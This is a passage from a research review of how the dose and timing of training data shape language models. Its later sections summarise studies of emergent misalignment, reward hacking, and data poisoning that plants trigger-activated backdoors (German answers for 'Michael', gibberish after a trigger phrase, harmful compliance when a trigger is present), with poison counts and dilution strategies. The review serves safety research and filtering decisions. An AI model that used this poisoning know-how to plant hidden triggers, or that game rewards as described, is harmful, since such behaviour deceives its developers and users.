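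Zhang and colleagues also divided a fixed compute budget between mid-training and reinforcement learning, giving reinforcement learning 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of it. Both stages used problems with 11 to 14 operations. A 20% share for reinforcement learning gave the best single-attempt accuracy on new problems of that length, while 80% worked better on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Both curves therefore peak between the extremes, but the best split depends on the difficulty of the test. The team attributes this to mid-training supplying the basic skills and reinforcement learning finding new ways to combine them.

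Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, studied early reasoning data at a much larger scale. They trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens, with either no added reasoning data or a 20% share of it. They then fine-tuned the models on the same high-quality worked solutions. The tests differ between stages, so scores are comparable only within a column.

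| Reasoning data in pretraining | Average after pretraining | Average after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| None, with twice the fine-tuning data | – | 34.0 |
| Small, high-quality set | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Large, varied set | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both sets | 64.1 | 51.0 |

After reinforcement learning, the model pretrained on both sets scored 56.7, while the model pretrained without reasoning data scored 37.9. Akter and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can't make up for a lack of reasoning data in pretraining.

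The experiment doesn't test that claim at equal doses. A 20% share of a trillion tokens is 200 billion tokens of reasoning data. Doubling the fine-tuning set added 4.8 million examples. That would be about 150 billion tokens if every example filled the 32,000-token limit, and most are probably much shorter. The models with early reasoning data were therefore trained on more of it in total, so the result combines the effects of amount and timing.

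Repetition may also explain part of the gap between the two reasoning sets, which the team attributes to scale and diversity. The large set has 336 billion tokens, enough to fill the 20% share without repetition. The small one has only 1.2 million examples, so the model must have seen them several times.

Adding the small set to the large one made no difference to the average after pretraining but raised it by 4.3 points after fine-tuning. A developer who measured the response only after pretraining would have dropped the small set. Fan and colleagues found more generally that the ranking of pretraining mixtures can change during fine-tuning. Across their nine mixtures, the correlation between accuracy before and after fine-tuning averaged 0.59 for the larger models and 0.49 for the smaller ones. For the inference test MNLI, the correlation was −0.34 in the smaller models, although with nine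 mixtures a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

More reasoning data could also hurt when it came late. Doubling a fine-tuning set of mixed quality left the average score almost unchanged but lowered the mathematics score from 28.4 to 23.5. Because only two doses were tested, the result shows a decline but doesn't locate a peak.

### The same share in a different order

Ma, Yu and colleagues studied when to show code before these experiments, in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023). They compared 2.6-billion-parameter models pretrained with and without code. The model with code did better on all six reasoning and programming tests, while adding code only during fine-tuning gave mixed results. They concluded that code helps general reasoning more in pretraining than in fine-tuning. The evidence is fairly weak by current standards. The gain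 on the logic test, from 36.4 to 40.9%, appears to be one question out of 22, and the code model also trained on more data and used a different vocabulary.

Ma and colleagues also tried three ways of ordering the data during fine-tuning, each with 37.5% code overall. Starting with 50% code and reducing it to 30% gave the best score for writing programs, 24.9, compared with 23.7 for a constant share and 23.4 for a rising share. The same order gave the worst scores on science questions and analogies. These differences are only one or two points, which is enough to justify testing order but too small to favor a particular order.

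A small experiment with child-directed speech shows how much the apparent best share can depend on how the data is presented. Haga, Fukatsu and colleagues (2024), in *BabyLM Challenge*, studied variation sets, in which a speaker repeats a message in slightly different words, such as "What do you want?" and "Can you tell me what you want?" They trained a 124-million-parameter model on 10 million words of child-directed speech and replaced between 0 and 100% of it with artificial variation sets. The table gives accuracy on BLiMP, a grammar test, after three passes over the data.

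| Share of variation sets | Joined in one sequence | In successive batches | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.8 | 60.8 | 61.0 |
| 20% | 59.0 | 60.4 | 61.1 |
| 40% | 58.4 | 60.6 | 60.0 |
| 60% | 57.9 | 61.1 | 61.2 |
| 80% | 57.7 | 61.5 | 60.8 |
| 100% | 57.8 | 61.6 | 61.1 |

The best share of variation sets was 0% when the model saw each set as one sequence and 100% when the sentences in a set came in successive batches. The best share also depended on the test. When each set was one sequence, scores on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, rose from 68.1 with no variation sets to a high of 69.8 at a 60% share.

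The runs in the 0% row contain no variation sets and differ only in how the team shuffled the ordinary speech, so the gaps between their scores, 0.2 points on BLiMP and 0.7 on GLUE, give a rough idea of the noise. The three-point fall for joined sets is therefore probably real, while the rise for successive batches is less certain and the ups and downs in the shuffled column mean little. Joined sets may teach less grammar because the model can predict much of each sentence by copying from the one before. Haga and colleagues point to another possible cause, that more variation sets leave less room for varied speech.

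## Fine-tuning runs that vary the share of harmful examples

In most experiments, as expected, the model behaves worse as the share of harmful examples in its fine-tuning set grows, though the share at which the harm begins differs between experiments. In a few, harmful examples have almost no effect on their own but a large effect once researchers dilute them with harmless ones.

Most of these experiments measure emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful examples. Betley and colleagues first reported it in OpenAI's GPT-4o. After they fine-tuned the model on insecure code, it gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

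### Where misalignment starts

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 answers and varied the share of bad answers. Misalignment appeared at a 25% share when the bad answers were subtly incorrect health advice, but only at 75% when they were insecure code.

When only 5% of the code or health advice was bad, the misalignment score was still zero, but one feature inside the model had already become substantially more active. The team found this feature with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into separate features. It is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering GPT-4o towards this "toxic persona" feature made it misaligned, and steering misaligned models away from it reduced their misalignment.

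Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, used the same model and the same number of examples. They conclude that 10% incorrect data is enough to cause a dramatic drop in both performance and safety, but their tables don't support the safety claim. This table gives the rate of harmful answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on financial advice.

| Incorrect share | Obviously incorrect advice | Subtly incorrect advice |
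|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 9.5% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 22.5% | 38.9% |

Models trained on incorrect code scored 0% at every share. The quality of the financial advice did fall at a 10% share. The original GPT-4o gave excellent answers to 89 of 100 finance questions, while the model trained with 10% obviously incorrect advice gave only 16, although nearly all its other answers were good. But the original model had no fine-tuning, and without a model fine-tuned only on correct advice, there is no way to tell whether the incorrect answers caused the drop or whether the correct training answers were plainer than GPT-4o's own.

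The real disagreement is therefore between a threshold at or below 25% for health advice and one between 50 and 75% for financial advice. The topics and tests both differ. Ouyang and colleagues set the model to give its single most likely answer to each question, so a model that would answer harmfully one time in twenty could easily pass. The grader is a less likely explanation, because Wang and colleagues used a stricter one than Betley and colleagues, which should make misalignment appear only at a higher share of harmful examples.

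*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the reported rate of misalignment depends on the dataset, model, training setup, judge and scoring threshold, and that misalignment can be hard to tell apart from a general loss of ability. The high threshold for code may be partly an artefact of grading, because models trained on insecure code tend to answer with code, which the grader in the persona experiments did not count as misaligned.

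The harmful share is also a crude measure of dose. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) estimated how much individual training examples contribute to misalignment and found that sorting them into benign and malign is too simple. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) instead measured dose by how explicitly harmful the training answers are. In Qwen2.5 models, insecure code, the least explicit, produced almost no broad misalignment. The rate was 21.7% for bad medical advice, 13.9% for risky financial advice, and 6.4% for advice on extreme sports, the most explicit. The paper calls this curve non-monotonic, but the datasets cover different topics and differ in much more than explicitness. The curve is consistent with a smaller result from Wang and colleagues, who found that subtly incorrect advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously incorrect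 advice.

### Reasoning can hide the change

The threshold can also depend on whether the model reasons before it answers. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, an open model whose reasoning users can switch on or off. The training sets used the same 6,000 medical questions and differed only in the share of harmful answers.

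Kaplan then used 30 questions, each worded six ways, to test whether the models would accept more resources, access or influence than a task needed. An answer counted as aligned if the model declined the excess. In the table, drift is the change in the percentage of aligned answers compared with a model fine-tuned only on correct advice. The last two columns give the share of new medical questions that the models answered harmfully.

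| Harmful share | Drift, reasoning on | Drift, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% |

With reasoning on, the result is a threshold curve, flat up to a 75% share of harmful examples. With reasoning off, the same weights give a steady decline. Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase, also declined, by 18.6 points at a 75% share and 30.6 points at 100%.

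Limited precision doesn't fully explain the flat part of the curve. With reasoning on, the test could detect a drift of about three points, and a second model trained on 75% harmful examples with another seed drifted by only 2.3. A ceiling effect can't be the main explanation either, although the reasoning models started with 96.6% aligned answers. With reasoning off, training on 75% harmful examples reduced the odds of an aligned answer from about 7 to 1 to about 1.3 to 1. The same proportional reduction with reasoning on would have lowered aligned answers to about 84%, a drop of 12 points instead of the observed one point.

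In a separate test at the 75% share, allowing the model at most 256 tokens of reasoning cut drift from 20.9 points to 4.7, even though the limit usually stopped the model before it finished reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of dots or a repeated stock sentence seemed to remove about a third of the drift, but that result is less certain. Misaligned reasoning came before an aligned answer in only 6 of 349 replies at the 75% share, so the model was rarely reaching a bad conclusion and then concealing it.

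Kaplan suggests two main explanations. The training answers contained no reasoning, so fine-tuning may have changed mostly how the model answers without reasoning, or reasoning may bring back behaviour from the model's earlier safety training. Fine-tuning on the same answers with reasoning included would help distinguish between these explanations, but nobody has run that experiment on this series.

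Internal measurements followed the curve measured with reasoning off. When 75% of the examples were harmful, a measure of power-seeking had reached 71% of its full shift. Fine-tuning on correct medical advice alone shifted this measure about twice as much as the additional shift from harmful answers, so such measurements need to be compared with those from benign fine-tuning.

### Prompts that resemble the harmful data

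A model can also behave well on ordinary questions but badly when a prompt resembles its harmful training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and helpful chat answers, then asked the models eight standard questions about topics other than code. At shares of insecure code up to 90%, the average rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1.

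The team then asked the same questions but told the models to format their answers as Python strings. At a 20% share of insecure code, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. At 90%, the figures were 25.0% and 43.3%. For GPT-4o, nearly all of the increase had occurred by the 20% share, and even 5% insecure code produced some misalignment.

Without the formatting instruction, these models stayed aligned at shares where Wang and colleagues had found mild misalignment. The type of harmless data probably explains part of the difference. Wang and colleagues diluted insecure code with secure code, so the format of an example did not show whether it was harmful. When the harmless data is chat answers, a model can learn to behave badly with code and well in conversation, and the standard questions test only conversation.

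The harmful and harmless examples don't need such different formats. In another experiment, all the training data was recipes, and those for fish contained a poisonous ingredient. When 20% of the recipes were harmful, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When the team gave the questions a maritime setting, 8.7% of answers were misaligned for one about boredom on a fishing trip and 4.3% for one about making quick money. Here too, misalignment rose with the share of harmful recipes.

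The average rate of misaligned answers under the coding instruction rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but the rate on some individual questions peaked and then fell. When GPT-4o was offered one wish, for example, misaligned answers were most common at an intermediate share of insecure code. On other questions, misalignment appeared abruptly above a threshold. The average can still rise when increases on some questions outweigh declines on others.

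This reversal has better support than most. Dubiński and colleagues trained six models with different seeds at shares of 20, 50 and 90%, and the 95% confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap. However, the study covered eight questions and two models, and the clearest reversals among that many curves may be partly due to chance.

They don't propose a mechanism for the peaks. One possibility is that a model trained mostly on insecure code starts answering some questions with code. If the judge doesn't count code as misaligned, the measured rate would fall without the model becoming any safer.

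### Dilution that strengthens the effect

In all these experiments, undiluted harmful data had a clear effect in at least one test. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where harmful data has almost no effect until it is mixed with harmless data. The name refers to homeopaths' belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

Their main experiment uses a harmless trait, answering in German. It relies on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though they have no visible connection to the trait. One copy of Qwen3-8B, instructed to answer only in German, wrote lists of numbers for a user called Michael. An ordinary copy wrote lists for users with other names or no name. None of the lists contained any German.

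The team fine-tuned fresh copies of the model on these lists, then asked those copies everyday questions. The lists from the German-speaking copy are the poisoned examples, the other lists are the clean examples, and the name Michael is the trigger.

| Design | Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Answers to Michael in German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added-data | 5,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Added-data | 5,000 | 100,000 | 72.0% |
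| Fixed-total | 0 | 30,000 | 0% |
| Fixed-total | 9,000 | 21,000 | 58.7% |
| Fixed-total | 30,000 | 0 | 0% |

None of these models answered other users in German. With the total fixed, the curve peaks at a 30% poisoned share. A researcher who compared only the two ends of the curve would conclude that the poisoned lists have no effect.

Adding clean examples also lengthens training, so the team checked whether longer training caused the effect. A model trained on only the 5,000 poisoned lists, for as many steps as the largest mixture, still gave no German answers. With 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, the rate of German answers never exceeded 4%. The team ran this check only for the largest mixture, but the difference is too large for longer training to explain. Removing the names from every example eliminated the effect in all nine settings tested.

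The peak is well established, but its position and height are not. In a second set of runs with newly generated lists, a 30% share gave a rate of 36.7%, and the highest rate came at 35%. Models that learned Spanish or French in the same way had curves of the same shape.

Poisoned examples had an effect only above a threshold number. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned lists had no effect, 500 led to 18.0% German answers by the end of training, and 1,500 led to 70.0%. Near this threshold, adding clean data eventually weakened the effect, so the added-data curve can also change direction. With 500 poisoned lists, the rate of German answers fell almost to zero as the number of clean lists rose from 50,000 to 200,000, because most batches then contained no poisoned examples.

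### Other traits and exceptions

Subliminal learning usually requires two models with the same starting weights, so Clarke and colleagues looked for the effect in cases that don't depend on matching weights. The table compares the best mixtures to training on poisoned examples alone.

| Trait | Poisoned examples only | With clean examples | With clean examples, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% | at most 6.1% |
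| Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Digits misread as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% | at most 0.3% |

In the first case, the poisoned examples answered requests to name a bird with names that have gone out of use since the 1830s. Such answers can lead a model to talk about other subjects as if it lived in the 19th century. The team kept 600 poisoned examples and added 20,000 with current names. The judge was lenient, since only 55.5% of the answers it had counted showed a coherent persona when a person checked 220 of them, from a different model, and a second rater was stricter still. The true rates are therefore probably much lower, but the judge's leniency can't explain why the persona appeared only for Michael.

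The second case matters most for safety. The poisoned examples show reward hacking, exploiting how a task is scored instead of doing it well. They came with an inoculation prompt, an instruction that openly asks for the unwanted behaviour. Developers use such prompts in training so that the model links the behaviour to the request and doesn't show it unasked. The clean examples were the original model's answers to similar tasks under an ordinary prompt.

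After training on the poisoned examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% before any fine-tuning. The rate was 15.7% when 20% or 27% of the examples were poisoned. A similar prompt that didn't mention reward hacking produced about 10%. Every run had 970 examples and the same number of steps, so training length can't explain the differences. Each run's reported rate is the worst of five checkpoints, but this inflates the rates only slightly, since models trained on clean examples alone reached 5.4% by the same method.

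The third case is a small network that reads handwritten digits. Its training data included 500 poisoned images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in a corner and the wrong label, 7. The data also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. With these data, the network misread 9.8% of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7 when the patch was added to them. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 to the training data raised this rate to 60.5%, although each poisoned image then came up about eight times in training instead of 38. Adding 9,000 clean images of the other digits lowered the rate to 6.2%.

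The effect usually appears only when the clean data resembles the poisoned data in this way. It disappeared when general instructions replaced the clean number lists or bird names. However, in the reward-hacking experiment, one set of general instructions still gave 9.7%, less than the 15.7% from matched examples but more than the poisoned examples gave alone.

There were several exceptions:

- Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller open model, learned the German trait from poisoned lists alone when it had 50,000 or more.
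- Qwen3-8B learned it from 30,000 poisoned lists alone if the team added Michael's name after the lists were complete.
- Risky financial advice made Qwen3-8B misaligned without any clean data, and the team found no homeopathic learning with that dataset. Clean data only confined the misalignment to prompts with the trigger, as in the experiments of Dubiński and colleagues.

The evidence is narrow. Both language models are small, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the team constructed the poisoned data to produce the effect. Nearly all the runs used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. When the team updated all the weights in Gemma, the model learned the German trait in all nine runs, then lost it in six. The team did not test larger models this way or look for the effect in pretraining.

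### Why contrast could help

Every poisoned example contains both the trigger and the task, such as Michael's name and a request for numbers, so either could explain the trait. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, which makes the trigger the better explanation. In the clinic's classifier, by contrast, extra data helped by reducing random error in a threshold.

Clarke and colleagues express the idea as ridge regression, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients. Let the trait have size 1 in each poisoned example and 0 in each clean one. The model attributes a part b_task to the task and a part b_trig to the trigger. It chooses them to minimise

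n_p × (1 − b_task − b_trig)² + (a + q × n_c) × b_task² + c × b_trig²

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The constant a is the penalty for changing the model's response to the task, and c is the penalty for changing its response to the trigger. The team assumes that a is much smaller than c, because the task takes up most of the prompt while the trigger is only a name. With poisoned examples alone, attributing the trait to the task therefore incurs a smaller penalty than attributing it to the trigger.

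Setting the slopes to zero gives

n_p × (1 − b_task − b_trig) = (a + q × n_c) × b_task = c × b_trig

The everyday test questions contain the trigger but not the task, so only b_trig affects the answers. Solving for it gives the fraction of the trait that appears, which the team calls L:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

The following results are for 5,000 poisoned examples, with q = 1 and the team's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500.

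| Clean examples | L |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 0.63 |
| 20,000 | 0.73 |
| 100,000 | 0.76 |
| no limit | 0.77 |

Without clean examples, L can't exceed a/(a + c), or about 0.03, however many poisoned examples there are. Unrelated data has q = 0, so adding it changes nothing. With 30,000 examples in total, L is 0 when all of them are clean, 0.81 when 30% are poisoned, 0.83 when 50% are poisoned, and 0.03 when all of them are poisoned.

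Activations in two of the German-trait models support this account. The team compared them with the shift caused by an explicit instruction to answer in German. In the model trained only on poisoned lists, activations moved slightly in that direction for every user, as expected if the model links the trait weakly to everything. In the model trained on the mixture, they moved much further for Michael and barely at all for other users.

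The formula fits the general shape of the curves better than the position of their peaks. If a is small, the predicted peak is at a poisoned share of √q / (1 + √q), which is 50% for perfectly matched data. The German experiment peaked at 30 to 35%, a minor discrepancy because the predicted curve is nearly flat there. The bird-name experiment is harder to explain, because with 5,000 total examples, Gemma-3-4b-it showed the persona most often at poisoned shares of 8 and 15%. Peaks there would require a q of about 0.03 or less, which would mean the clean bird names were almost unrelated to the poisoned ones.

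The formula also leaves out batches and the optimizer. Without batches, it can't explain why very heavy dilution weakens the effect. The optimizer mattered a great deal, as Gemma-3-4b-it never learned the German trait when trained with plain gradient descent instead of the usual adaptive method. The formula also can't explain how the same model learned the trait from enough poisoned lists alone.

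The regression also predicts that more examples of both kinds should always strengthen the effect. But in another experiment, where a misaligned model wrote the number lists, training on about 4,700 poisoned and 95,300 clean lists made 70% of answers for Michael misaligned, while training on 150,000 of each made only 26% misaligned. Clarke and colleagues therefore call the regression a simplified hypothesis.

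### When the count matters and the share does not

The largest poisoning experiments found that the amount of clean data makes hardly any difference, which is surprising if clean data can strengthen poisoned data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on ordinary text plus a small number of documents meant to teach them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. No model learned this from 100 such documents, but every model learned it from 250, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens.

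The team also continued pretraining an existing model on data that was 0.1 to 5% poisoned, this time teaching it to switch from English to German after the trigger. Its success at switching depended on how many poisoned examples it had seen so far, and hardly at all on their share of the data. Further training on clean text alone slowly weakened the behaviour.

One fine-tuning experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. How well the model learned this depended on the number of poisoned examples, while the amount of ordinary instruction data mixed in made little difference.

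These results are compatible with homeopathic learning, because the models always had a contrast to learn from. Each fine-tuning set included as many refusals of harmful questions without the trigger as poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues varied the unrelated data, which also has little effect in the regression account. In pretraining, billions of tokens of normal text without the trigger supplied the contrast. The formula gives a similar result. When matched clean data is abundant, the last term disappears and L becomes 1 / (1 + c/n_p), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples.

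The two sets of experiments gave different results under extreme dilution. In the German experiment, 500 poisoned lists lost most of their effect once batches contained fewer than one poisoned list on average. In the largest pretraining run, 250 documents were spread over 260 billion tokens, so nearly all batches must have contained none, yet the model still learned the behaviour. The limit in the German experiment may therefore apply only to weak, indirect signals, since a number list is much weaker evidence of German than a page of gibberish is of gibberish.

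The thresholds for emergent misalignment could also be numbers of harmful examples rather than shares. Wang and colleagues, Ouyang and colleagues and Kaplan always used 6,000 examples, so a 25% share meant 1,500 harmful examples and a 90% share meant 5,400. Clarke and colleagues varied the total and found that the same poisoned share had a strong effect in a large set and none in a small one. Until someone varies the total for bad advice, a developer with 60,000 examples can't tell whether the 25% threshold for health advice means 15,000 incorrect answers or 1,500.

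## What a data ablation can tell a safety decision

Suppose a data ablation finds a response of y₀ without a kind of text and y₁ at a dose of d₁. A straight line through these two points predicts

y(d) = y₀ + (d / d₁) × (y₁ − y₀)

at any other dose d. Using this prediction for a real training run means assuming that

- the response follows a straight line, both between the two doses and beyond them;
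- the effect is the same in a larger model and a longer run;
- the effects of separate data sources add up;
- the test would reveal an effect if there were one.

### Where the straight line goes wrong

In the 4chan experiment, toxicity after DPO was 38.9 with no 4chan text and 27.5 at a 10% share. A straight line through these points predicts 16.1 at a 20% share, but the measured value was 29.3, so the line overstates the benefit of toxic text by 13 points. A developer who had tested only 0 and 20% would have understated the benefit at 10% by almost 7 points, because a straight line between those results gives 34.1.

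With doses of 0, h and 2h, the error of the first kind of prediction is

y(2h) − 2 × y(h) + y(0) = 29.3 − 55.0 + 38.9 = 13.2

This quantity measures how much the curve bends.

Predictions can also be wrong inside the tested range. In the experiment on homeopathic learning, models trained on only clean number lists or only poisoned ones answered Michael in German 0% of the time. Linear interpolation between those two results gives 0% for every mixture, but at a 30% poisoned share the measured rate was 58.7%.

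A curve that never changes direction can still be far from straight. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.2-billion-parameter image generator on about 8 million pictures, varying the share that a classifier had flagged as unsafe. They counted unsafe pictures among 10,000 outputs, mostly from prompts designed to elicit them. The last column extends a straight line through the first two results.

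| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe outputs | Straight-line prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 33.1% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 48.3% |

Removing all the unsafe images improves the rate by almost ten percentage points, but cutting their share from 9.6% to 5% improves it by less than one, so someone who tried only the partial cut might give up on filtering. The two highest doses contain duplicated images, so repetition rises along with the unsafe share. Still, a second seed reproduced the rates at 0, 1.2 and 9.6% to within 0.4 points, which is good evidence that the curve levels off.

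### When a small run gives the wrong sign

In the worked example of the planted biographies, the critical share was 25% for the original model and 1.8% for a model with ten times the capacity. If a filter cuts the share of biographies from 30% to 5%, the original model stores none of them and the filter appears completely effective, but the larger model still stores all 200,000.

Which of two datasets is better can also change with scale. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, with five filtered versions of the same sample. With little compute, the unfiltered text gave the worst results. But in models with at least 330 million parameters, it overtook all five filtered versions once training was long enough. In a model with 15 million parameters, it showed no sign of overtaking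 most of the filtered versions, even after training on 100 billion tokens.

Repetition probably explains much of this. The strictest filter kept 2.1% of the text, or about 14 million tokens, so a run of 11 billion tokens repeats them almost 800 times, compared with only 16 times for the unfiltered sample. These filters also target low quality, not danger, so the result is a reason for caution about small runs, not an argument against safety filters.

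Safety does not consistently improve or worsen with model size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) collects findings that larger models were more inclined to flatter users and easier to poison, but that models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew.

### Giving every example its own effect

A developer can't retrain a model once for each document to see which ones matter. Influence functions estimate the answer from a single trained model. The influence of training example i on a response φ is

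influence = −∇φᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇ℓ_i

where ℓ_i is the loss on example i. The symbol ∇ stands for how a quantity changes as each of the model's weights changes, and H describes the curvature of the total loss. The formula gives the effect of counting example i very slightly more. To predict the effect of removing the example, one reverses the sign. For a thousand examples, one adds up a thousand such effects.

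A datamodel arrives at a similar list by experiment. The researcher trains many models on random subsets of the data and fits

response = b + w_1 × x_1 + … + w_n × x_n

where x_i is 1 if the subset includes example i and 0 if it doesn't. Each example again has a single effect, w_i, regardless of what else is in the data.

Both methods can work well for finding the examples that matter most. *Bergson* (2026), which describes a software library for this kind of analysis, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens, mostly from papers on hazardous biology. It then scored each token by its contribution to the model's answers to biosecurity questions. Removing the highest-scoring tokens raised the loss on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for removing tokens at random. This result supports the ranking of the tokens, but it doesn't show that their scores add up to the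 effect of removing them together.

The regression that Clarke and colleagues used to explain homeopathic learning shows how badly such a sum can fail. With 9,000 poisoned and 21,000 clean lists, L, the fraction of the trait that appears, is 0.81. One more poisoned list raises it by

L² × c / n_p² = 0.65 × 1,500 / 9,000² = 0.000012

and one more clean list raises it by 0.0000022. Multiplying by the number of lists attributes 0.11 to the poisoned ones and 0.05 to the clean ones.

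| Change | Prediction from adding influences | Result in the regression |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all poisoned lists | 0.70 | 0 |
| Remove all clean lists | 0.76 | 0.03 |

The influences are exact for small changes. They fail here because the effect of each kind of list depends on the other, and a sum of separate effects cannot represent that. A formula could include a term for every pair, as some mixture laws do for pairs of sources, but millions of documents would produce too many pairs to manage.

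### Influence that changes during training

Influence also changes during training. The standard formula assumes that training ends at a single stable minimum, which neural networks generally don't have. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that works at any point in training and measures how the losses on two examples vary together across models close to the current one.

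One analysis treats a change in what the model has learned as a switch between two phases. If π is the probability of the new phase, part of a training example's influence is proportional to π × (1 − π). This product is zero before and after the switch and reaches its maximum of 0.25 halfway through, so influence can peak while the model is learning something new. Influence can also change sign if the two phases use the example differently.

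Lee and colleagues tested how a training example's influence changes as a small network learns the features of animals and plants. The network first separates animals from plants, then mammals from birds. Training on "dog" helps it learn about "sparrow" in the first stage, because both are animals, but hurts in the second, because only one is a bird. Retraining without "dog" gave the same pattern. They also removed examples for short periods only, and the loss changed most when the removal coincided with peak estimated influence. In language models, they found similar sudden changes in influence for tokens involved in induction patterns.

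For a safety decision, this means that a document can have little influence on the finished model and still have shaped it earlier in training. An ablation late in training may also show an effect of the opposite sign from one that covers the whole run.

### Tests that miss the effect

Friedrich and colleagues found their dose-response curve only with adversarial prompts. With ordinary prompts, about 1% of the outputs were unsafe at every dose, so a developer who tested only ordinary prompts would have concluded that unsafe training images do no harm. Later training can also change the result. After fine-tuning on a small set of entirely safe photographs, the model trained without flagged images produced unsafe outputs 8.7 percentage points more often.

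Multiple-choice tests can also overstate what a model knows. WMDP-Bio, a widely used set of four-option questions, is a harmless stand-in for knowledge of biological weapons. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so a model could lose a lot of its knowledge and still do well. They removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone and also tested a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

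### Removing hazardous technical text

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about hazardous biology. One filter removed every document that contained at least two terms on a blocklist, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in the final stage. A milder filter ran a classifier on those documents and removed only the ones it labeled hazardous. The last column shows results on a general knowledge test.

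| Filter, main stage | Filter, final stage | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, options hidden | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Blocklist | With classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| With classifier | With classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| With classifier | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% |

On the harder test, all the filtered models score close to the 25% expected from guessing, so they show almost no knowledge of the material. The gaps between filtered and unfiltered models are far larger than the sampling error, which is about 1.6 points for multiple choice and 1.3 for the harder test, but the differences among the four filters are not. The table's five rows therefore effectively compare no filtering with strict filtering and leave the curve between them unmeasured. The team also released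 a model whose filter removed only 0.94% of documents in the main stage. Testing it on the same questions would add a useful intermediate point.

Other filtering studies vary the dose more. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments at Anthropic on filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team tried several cut-offs for a classifier that scores how harmful a document is. At the cut-off they chose, accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, with no significant loss on harmless tests. One two-step filter slightly increased accuracy on the hazardous questions, although its second classifier had done best on synthetic test documents. The team suggests that real pretraining documents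 differ too much from the synthetic ones, but the increase is small enough that it could also be noise.

Rathi and Radford (2026) ran the widest sweep in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using ordinary medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed between 3 and 50% of all tokens from the training data of models with 521 million parameters. For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing individual tokens damaged biology knowledge less than removing whole documents.

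The experiments also varied model size from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and the filters became more effective with scale. At the largest size, an unfiltered run needed one seven-thousandth of the compute to reach the same loss on medical text as a run with medical tokens removed, and about one thirtieth to match a run with medical documents removed. A developer who tested only the smallest models would have underestimated the benefit of filtering larger models' data.

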